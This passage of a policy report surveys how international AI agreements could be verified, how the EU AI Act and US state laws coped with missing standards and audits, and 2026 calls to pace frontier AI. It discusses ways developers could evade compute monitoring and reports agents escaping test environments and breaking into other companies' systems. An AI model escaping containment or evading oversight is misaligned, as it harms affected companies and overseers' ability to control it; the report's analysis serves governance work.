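The other two capacities apply across all the targets. Operationalisation means turning goals such as fairness into requirements that an engineer can meet, and ecosystem monitoring means tracking how the industry and its risks change. Reuel and colleagues leave out work that makes AI systems safer, such as alignment research, unless it supports governance. They do not claim that all the tools on their list are possible.

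The evidence of the field's growth is mostly events. *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) gives the programme of a one-day meeting in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research. According to the event page, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (TAIG @ ICML, 2025), 225 people attended the social afterwards. Some weeks earlier, more than 150 people gathered in Washington for a conference on technical tools for AI policy, according to a press release that its organiser, the research group FAR.AI, published under the heading *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

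The ICML workshop returned in July 2026, in Seoul. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, its organisers, Soder and Wei, described growing interest but said the field still lacked a regular venue of its own. Organisers in Hong Kong scheduled a separate meeting for that November, according to TAIG 2026's *2026 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance* (2026). These figures show that a community exists, but a reception attended by a few hundred people is little evidence of how many work on verification full time or how much money they have.

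The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produces a noticeable part of this research. It campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, which it believes would probably kill everyone if built under present conditions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the six papers its governance team presented in Seoul, including Cankaya's, which won the best paper award. If most researchers in the field shared MIRI's views, they might study how to verify a halt more often than whether to have one.

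### Pilot projects

The first pilots address some conditions that laboratory tests left out. Amodo, the engineering firm that models its work on nuclear test detection, is assembling a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps will record traffic between the machines, and DiFR, the method for separating rounding noise from real changes, will check re-run work against that record.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed in which other people try to defeat monitors fitted to racks of H100 servers inside a working research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is better evidence than a developer's test of its own monitors, because the attackers gain nothing if the monitors succeed. But a cooperative cluster is still very different from a data centre whose owner is trying to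 cheat.

Amodo also says that some tools can serve several rules, while others can check only one claim, such as that a group of chips never trains models. The firm has asked governments and companies which claims they most want checked. Until they choose, engineers have to guess what to build, so tools are missing partly because governments have not decided what they want to limit.

### What the feasibility studies conclude

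Three studies from 2024 and 2025 examine rules on AI development as a whole and reach different conclusions about how soon states could verify them. One is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI.

| Study | Method | Main assumptions | Verdict on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Review of earlier work and talks with experts | Strong political will, and cheats with a state's resources | Probably feasible even at short notice if inspectors get physical access |
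| Harack and colleagues | Analysis of five families of agreement | Cheats can train across small sites, methods improve fast, and treaties may cover secret military work | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Review, 18 expert interviews and analysis of each method | Only work that uses thousands of chips for months | Achievable, but states could get round the devices until research advances |

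Scher and Thiergart consider how to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that an evaluation tests the right model. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of the study says governments could begin this almost immediately with current technology.

One of their more promising ideas for the second goal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link would carry the text of users' prompts and answers but not the much larger volumes of data that machines exchange during distributed training. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing the code. The third goal is the hardest to reach through access alone, because inspectors may have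 the right model but no valid test for it.

Harack and colleagues rate whether each kind of agreement can be verified today and whether it could be after five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to share knowledge of AI risks or to transfer chips as verifiable at both dates, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They also rate pooling resources for a shared project as verifiable today. The rating changes most for rules on data-centre computations, from "no" to "yes". It rises from "no" to "maybe" for a system to detect and respond to computing emergencies, and only from "very limited" to "limited" for regulation of AI-enabled weapons.

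The five years would go mainly into simple monitoring hardware that data centres could install, and into a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they could check secret work without exposing it. For weapons, the main barrier is political, because an army would have to reveal how its most sensitive equipment behaves.

Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions, and later research supports at least one of them. According to MIRI, a simulation by Robi Rahman found that a developer could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations using small groups of chips, each below the size that would trigger monitoring. The hardware would cost just under $4 billion, which would deter most companies, but a government that expected a decisive lead might consider it cheap.

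### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking large-scale AI work. Each, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so the others could catch what it missed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and suppliers that the inspectors may not trust |
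| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total work, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared part | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Fails if few people know and all are loyal |
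| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fails if staff lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard to prove to other countries, and provocative |

The last three layers need no new technology, and treaties and intelligence agencies have long used similar methods. Baker and colleagues say these layers could give some assurance with little preparation, but they do not estimate how much assurance.

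As with OpenAI's layers of safeguards, the benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the three had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66%, almost the 67% that deterred the middle temptation in the earlier worked example. But all three depend on people who know about the violation, so they could fail together. Suppose that half the time the secret team is so small and loyal that none of the three works, and that otherwise each has a 60% chance. Each layer still succeeds 30% of the time, but the combined chance falls to 47%.

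Chip-based layers would help most in those cases, because a meter does not depend on anyone talking. According to Baker and colleagues, a government could probably evade these layers until research makes substantial progress. The missing tools they list include tamper-proof server cases and tests for data designed to deceive inspectors. They also report finding plausible ways to address every problem they identified, though these may not work in practice.

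### Checking a ban on research

Limits on chips would slow AI development less if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same hardware. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, would therefore restrict dangerous research as well as training, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction. Scher says five of these, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

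Eight of the methods target secret projects, twelve target known developers and five target declared chips. The remaining three would keep models and methods from spreading. Some have substantial precedents. The United States has had resident inspectors from its nuclear regulator at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Others are weak, including lie detectors, as Scher admits. Scher thinks governments could easily introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements by staff, but that many of the checks on chips need substantial research.

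Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing to develop. Eight chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such machine. Researchers often need larger experiments to show that an innovation works, which gives inspectors another chance to detect it. Inspectors could also review the code of large training runs for undeclared techniques.

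Otherwise, inspectors would have to watch people. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. Once AI systems could do the research, that advantage would disappear, because secret projects would need no human experts who might talk. Whistleblowing is the easiest method to introduce now, but AI progress may therefore weaken it fastest. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

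### Where the studies disagree about tools and will

Scher and Thiergart treat political will as the main requirement. In their view, governments that were alarmed enough would admit inspectors, and that access would often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Harack and colleagues put more weight on tools, arguing that a workable way to verify compliance can make an otherwise impossible deal acceptable, and that research today can give governments more options later.

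Harack and colleagues disagree with Scher and Thiergart about data centres mostly because the two groups make different assumptions about access. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might cover that work. A state would then accept only equipment that revealed nothing except whether it was complying. If Scher and Thiergart are right that governments could be frightened into accepting intrusive inspection, the obstacle to data-centre rules is a lack of political will. The obstacle is a lack of tools if even frightened governments would keep inspectors out.

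Arms control history partly supports Scher and Thiergart. The Soviet Union accepted inspections that it had rejected for decades, and Britain's trial inspections of nuclear weapons sites needed only covers over sensitive objects. But those inspectors were looking for large stocks of weapons, which hosts could show them while hiding other things. In a data centre, the computation that inspectors need to check may be the secret. Access can replace missing technology for counting and watching known chips, but it cannot reveal sites that inspectors do not know about or make a poor evaluation valid.

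The newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, including some from the United States. It divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. It also examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims to check, and how both countries could come to trust verification research. The paper resembles the early work of the seismologists who designed a monitoring network before their governments agreed to a test ban. Unlike those seismologists, the researchers have no official mandate, and they say that practical arrangements will need further testing and the involvement of public authorities.

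### How far to trust the verdicts

All of these studies rely mainly on expert judgment. Harack and colleagues' "yes" and "no" ratings are approximate and have no error rates, and the same is true of the expert review of ways to check compliance with the biological weapons ban. Scher ranks methods by informally weighing their costs and benefits. Baker and colleagues published their study as a working paper, before formal peer review.

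The studies are also less independent than they look. Scher, Brundage, Reuel and Bucknall all contributed to the study by Harack and colleagues. Brundage also co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, and Baker contributed to the grid of open problems. Agreement among these studies, for instance that compute is the best thing to monitor, therefore partly reflects the views of the same small group.

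Most of these authors want verification to succeed, and some belong to organisations that campaign for AI limits, so they have an incentive to find that rules can be verified. Several still report inconvenient results, including Rahman's simulation and Scher's eight-chip figure. Their lists of obstacles are therefore more convincing than their timetables. A forecast that depends on five years of "serious effort" is hard to disprove, because its defenders can blame any failure on too little effort.

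### Objections to the field

Governments could use the monitoring tools to control people rather than AI. Reuel and colleagues warn that devices for watching the largest developers could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same chips legitimately. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of lawful research among the dangers of the 28 methods, several of which involve monitoring researchers' computers or searching their property.

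Shavit proposed covering only specialised data-centre chips, because policing personal computers would be ethically unacceptable. Baker and colleagues similarly limit their proposals to thousands of chips. These limits protect most people today, but if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, governments will have to choose between letting the rules lapse and extending surveillance to smaller users.

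Verification could also concentrate power. Whoever runs a global system for monitoring chips would learn what every large developer is doing, and a device that can report a violation may also be able to shut down a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action, and that both sides vet the monitoring devices and tightly restrict what they can do. These safeguards depend on the governments that the system is supposed to restrain.

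Critics also accuse the field of techno-solutionism, or offering technical answers to political questions. Reuel and colleagues accept that some problems of AI governance need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving a voice to countries that are affected by AI but do not build it. Better chips cannot settle who should decide which models are too dangerous. Technical tools may even hide that question if officials present a threshold chosen by a few engineers as a neutral measurement.

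Research can also be used to justify delay. In the 1980s, opponents of a nuclear test ban welcomed a slow new measuring method because working on it delayed negotiations, and a government that dislikes AI limits could use the promise of better devices in five years in the same way. This concern is partly answered by measures in the studies that do not have to wait for the devices, such as whistleblower protection and visits to known data centres.

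## Laws that depend on missing standards and audits

Laws already in force are better evidence than feasibility studies of what governments can enforce, because lawmakers have had to decide what to do when measurement and verification tools were not ready. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most useful case, since one part was delayed to wait for technical standards while another took effect without them.

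### How the AI Act uses standards

The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a medical device. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a hiring tool. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details.

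According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks Europe's official standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft them in a joint committee called JTC 21, set up in 2021. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, so regulators have to prove it is breaking the law.

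When a standard is missing, providers may show compliance in other ways, at their own cost and legal risk. Obeying and enforcing the duty is still possible, but more expensive and less predictable.

The presumption also gives the committee a lot of power. Suppose an accuracy standard only required a provider to choose a measure of accuracy, record the score and report it to customers. A company could meet that standard and still sell a tool that often rejects good applicants, and a regulator would have to show why this was unlawful.

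### Standards that came late

JTC 21 finished none of the standards by the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no model in international standards. The Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, did not match the Act's, and asked for a new standard.

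The table compares planned and actual dates. The planned dates for the drafts come from the catalogue entries for CEN's *prEN 18282* (cybersecurity) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (quality management).

| Step | Planned date | Actual or new date |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management draft goes out for public comment | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Quality management standard published | 31 January 2027 | July 2026 |
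| Cybersecurity draft goes out for public comment | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties begin for AI in products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The quality management standard was ready earlier than forecast, probably because the standards bodies shortened their procedure. Under the decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the public comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that the two bodies also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned this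 could undermine consensus.

Speed also made an existing complaint about transparency more serious. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An earlier inquiry concerned the committee's transparency rules and range of experts. People affected by AI systems have good reason to ask who wrote the standards if companies gain a legal presumption from them.

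The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. An auditor can check most of that by reading files and interviewing staff. Someone drafting a standard on accuracy or robustness also has to decide which tests count, so the easiest part may have been finished first. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the resulting presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management.

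The other standards may still arrive before the new deadline. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, just under a year after the draft went out for comment. The cybersecurity and risk management drafts both went out for comment in May 2026. If they take as long, the Commission will cite them in April 2027, which would leave providers about seven months to apply them. The cybersecurity draft has already been delayed by eight months, and another delay of that length would use up all of that time.

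### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

EU lawmakers moved the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons: standards and guidance were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities. Together, these delays would have raised the cost of complying by more than keeping the original date justified.

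The dates support the first reason. By 2 August 2026 the Commission had cited no standards for the EU AI Act, so each provider would have had to work out for itself what the ten areas required. Large companies could have paid lawyers and engineers to do this, but many smaller ones could not have.

The second reason has little to do with measurement, because a government can appoint a regulator without solving a scientific problem. It needs a budget, staff and a decision to do so. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required them by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

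The rival explanation for the delay is pressure from industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The companies had complained of complex and overlapping rules as well as missing standards, so finished standards would have addressed only some of their complaints.

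Other changes in the Omnibus also point to pressure for lighter rules, because late standards cannot explain them:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support it.
- Providers who conclude that their system is exempt from the high-risk duties have to register less information.
- All small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler quality management procedure, previously reserved for the smallest.
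- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and into separate rules, which should apply by August 2028.

In the preamble, the lawmakers justify these changes on grounds of burden, cost or simplification. They separately cite competitiveness as a reason to coordinate the Act with product rules. They maintain that the changes preserve the level of protection.

The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards and guidance were available, with a final deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, and advises companies not to expect another extension. Under the Commission's proposal, companies with experts on JTC 21 could have postponed their own duties by slowing work on the standards. With fixed dates, a company that wants the presumption of conformity has a reason to help finish the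 standards. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027, and nothing prevents them from postponing the duties a second time.

The postponement also exempts some systems for longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although separate terms apply to systems for public authorities. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design. Under the original date, the tool would have had to comply from its launch.

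Late standards were a real reason for some delay in the EU, but they do not explain its length, the exemption for systems launched in the meantime, or the lighter duties elsewhere in the package. Lawmakers could have let the duties begin in August 2026 with a period free of fines, as they did for general-purpose models, but they chose a postponement that industry also wanted.

### A ban without a standard

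In the same package, EU lawmakers added a ban that does not depend on a finished test. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

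Nobody has set an acceptable failure rate for these safeguards. The preamble lists examples, such as filters and training the model to refuse, and says providers should match the state of the art. Regulators and courts will have to decide what that means in each case, as courts already do when they judge whether a doctor or a builder took reasonable care. This makes outcomes less predictable for companies, but lawmakers accepted this because they wanted the ban soon. The same approach might not work for a rule on biological weapons, because a dangerous ability is harder to recognise than a forbidden image.

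### General-purpose models start with a code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, must also assess and reduce risks such as help with weapons, loss of control and hacking.

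No harmonised standards existed for any of this. The Commission instead endorsed a voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the law by another route. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard provides.

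The Act's rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems both faced missing standards and calls for a pause, yet the duties on general-purpose models began on time. This suggests that regulation can start without finished standards, though the comparison is imperfect. A few dozen companies make general-purpose models, and one office in Brussels supervises them, so officials can settle unclear points by talking to the companies. Thousands of companies make high-risk systems, and authorities in 27 countries supervise them. Without a common standard, those authorities might interpret the same duty differently.

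The duties on general-purpose models also began gently. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One asked developers about security, outside testing of their models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

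A regulator can enforce some requirements without a measurement method, as the second set of questions shows. The AI Office, like anyone else, can see that a company has not published a summary, though it may struggle to find out whether a published one is accurate. It can also ask whether outside experts tested a model before it tries to judge how good their tests were.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the companies had answered and officials were studying the replies. The Commission had then sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which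 models caused them and what the companies had changed.

The Act already requires developers to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she said the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Fines for hiding incidents don't help companies detect them.

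Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One likely reason is that the Act's duties on developers apply to models on the EU market, while the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. An amendment or a court ruling could settle the question, but better tests would not.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined any developer of general-purpose models or found one in breach. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow. Four months is a short time for an EU enforcement case, so the lack of fines is still weak evidence about whether the Commission has the tools or the will to enforce the law. Fines do carry political risk. Soares recounts that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google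 under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a "very big price".

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups want the Commission to go beyond asking developers questions and to use evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should learn to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, but it would have to use much the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

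### State laws in the United States

American states have relied even more on what companies say about themselves. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Companies must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but the law doesn't specify any tests or an acceptable level of risk.

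New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

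The New York case fits the political explanation better than the technical one. Legislators may have dropped the ban partly because nobody has a validated way to calculate the risk of critical harm, but courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable without a number, as they may have to under the EU's ban on intimate images. Missing measurement cannot explain the smaller fines, because a larger fine is no harder to calculate.

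Audits would go further than published plans because someone other than the developer would do the checking. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

### What auditors would test against

A financial auditor applies accounting rules that somebody else wrote. An AI auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or judge whether that framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

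The first kind of audit is possible today. If a framework promises that the company will run a hacking test before release and add safeguards above a certain score, an auditor can look for the test records and check whether the safeguards were in place. Such an audit would catch broken promises that publishing a framework alone does not reveal. But it gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easy to follow. A company could also lower its own standard before the next audit. Anthropic's repeated revisions of its policy show that this is possible.

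The second kind needs an agreed method and an agreed limit, and nobody has settled either. An auditor could say the company's threshold was too high, but the company could find another expert who disagreed, and a state regulator would have no standard for choosing between them.

Two Californian bills from 2025 tried to define who could audit, but left most decisions about audit methods to others. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have presented its own plan for reducing risk, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The scheme resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but with several private bodies in place of one committee.

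Competition between certifiers might lead to better methods, as supporters hoped, but it could also let developers shop for a lenient certifier. If five organisations each independently had a 70% chance of refusing to certify a badly run developer, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 83%. The attorney general could prevent this by rejecting weak plans, but would need a way to recognise them, so the state would still have to define an adequate audit itself.

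The other bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept complaints about them. A registry can expose conflicts of interest and keep out auditors with a record of misconduct, but it can't show whether an honest auditor's tests are valid. California would need an equivalent of the chemical proficiency tests, such as having auditors look for faults planted in models, before enrolment would be evidence of an auditor's skill.

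### Progress at NIST and ISO

The bodies that might supply a common method have made most progress on guidance for managing AI. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework helps organisations identify and handle risks but sets no pass marks. In it, NIST acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks.

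The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit such systems. Companies can already hire auditors who work to an international standard. These audits check whether a company has sensible procedures for managing AI and follows them, but not whether its latest model can help someone attack a power grid.

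State lawmakers who need a reference for audits by 2028 could adopt these documents. The resulting audits would, much like EN 18286, check how a company organises itself. Such checks are useful because a developer that keeps poor records is unlikely to notice its own failures. But the presumption that goes with them could mislead the public if people take a certificate for good management as proof that a model is safe.

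### How much missing methods changed each law

The laws differ in how they dealt with the gap.

| Law or rule | What lawmakers did | Effect of missing methods |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed them by 12 to 16 months | Large, but slow governments and industry pressure contributed |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Started on time with a voluntary code | Little delay, but officials rely on developers' own claims |
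| EU ban on AI intimate images | Required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | None on timing, though regulators must interpret the phrase |
| California's SB 53 | Let developers write their own frameworks | Probably made the duties vaguer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Dropped a ban on risky deployment and cut fines | Possibly some on the ban, none on the fines |
| Illinois' audits | Set a start date of 2028 | Depends on whether auditors have an agreed method by then |

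Finished standards would have made the biggest difference to the EU's high-risk duties. Companies could have complied in August 2026, and lawmakers would have lost their best argument for delay. For the most capable models, finished standards would mainly have helped regulators check developers' claims. None of the laws here forbids developing a general-purpose model above a measured level of danger, so they give no direct evidence of whether lawmakers would adopt such a limit once they could measure the danger.

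## What governments and companies did when asked for binding limits

Between July and November 2026, AI company employees, a leading chief executive and 22 political leaders asked for ways to restrain the most advanced AI systems. The US government responded with a voluntary accord. It also agreed with China on a channel for reporting dangerous incidents and a pledge about military decisions. The reasons people gave for acting or refusing are evidence of the obstacles to binding limits, although officials do not always give their real reasons.

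### Employees ask for tools

In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the ability to slow down later if necessary but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

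People who build these systems endorsed the missing-tools explanation, but they also gave a political reason. They said every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that no one actor is willing to stop alone. A reliable way to check that rivals were slowing down too would ease that pressure, provided the rivals also preferred to slow down.

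The signatories did not say which tools they wanted, and some had doubts. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam wrote that he did not know what form such tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The letter was a request for action by a government, so it committed the companies to nothing.

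### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed how badly agents could behave. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if companies used it to improve alignment.

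The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

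Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better with the "verifiability" that embedded evaluators provide. But he gave other reasons why the wider agreements would be hard to reach. He said some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. An earlier Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 similarly urged democracies not to squander their lead in computing power.

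Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Under this approach, companies would keep training more powerful models.

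The companies therefore accepted outside checks before they accepted any limit on training. By early December, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a shared perplexity limit and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed principles for legislation, but the leading developers had apparently not adopted a common limit. This delay counts somewhat against the view that verification is the main obstacle, though three months is a short time for rivals to negotiate a limit that may also require changes in the law.

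Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. An agreed slowdown would probably help the current leader keep its lead. Embedded evaluators could catch a company that broke the agreement, but they could not determine whether the terms were fair.

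### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the call to slow down, reasoning that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that shortly before meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". It also reports that he has called the wider alarm a "hoax".

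According to Alberto, Xi replied that Amodei's proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper Global Times accused the proposal's supporters of trying to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips as well as slow frontier AI development. Inspections could not resolve this objection, because reliable monitoring of an unequal limit would only make the inequality harder to escape. China might more readily accept a limit with equal terms, or one that gave it more access to chips.

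### The declaration by 22 leaders

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

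These leaders treated verification as something governments could build together. They acted mainly because AI systems had recently gotten around safeguards and because scientists and executives had issued warnings. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, added that the risks need international cooperation because they cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

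The declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign it at its launch. The document does not explain why.

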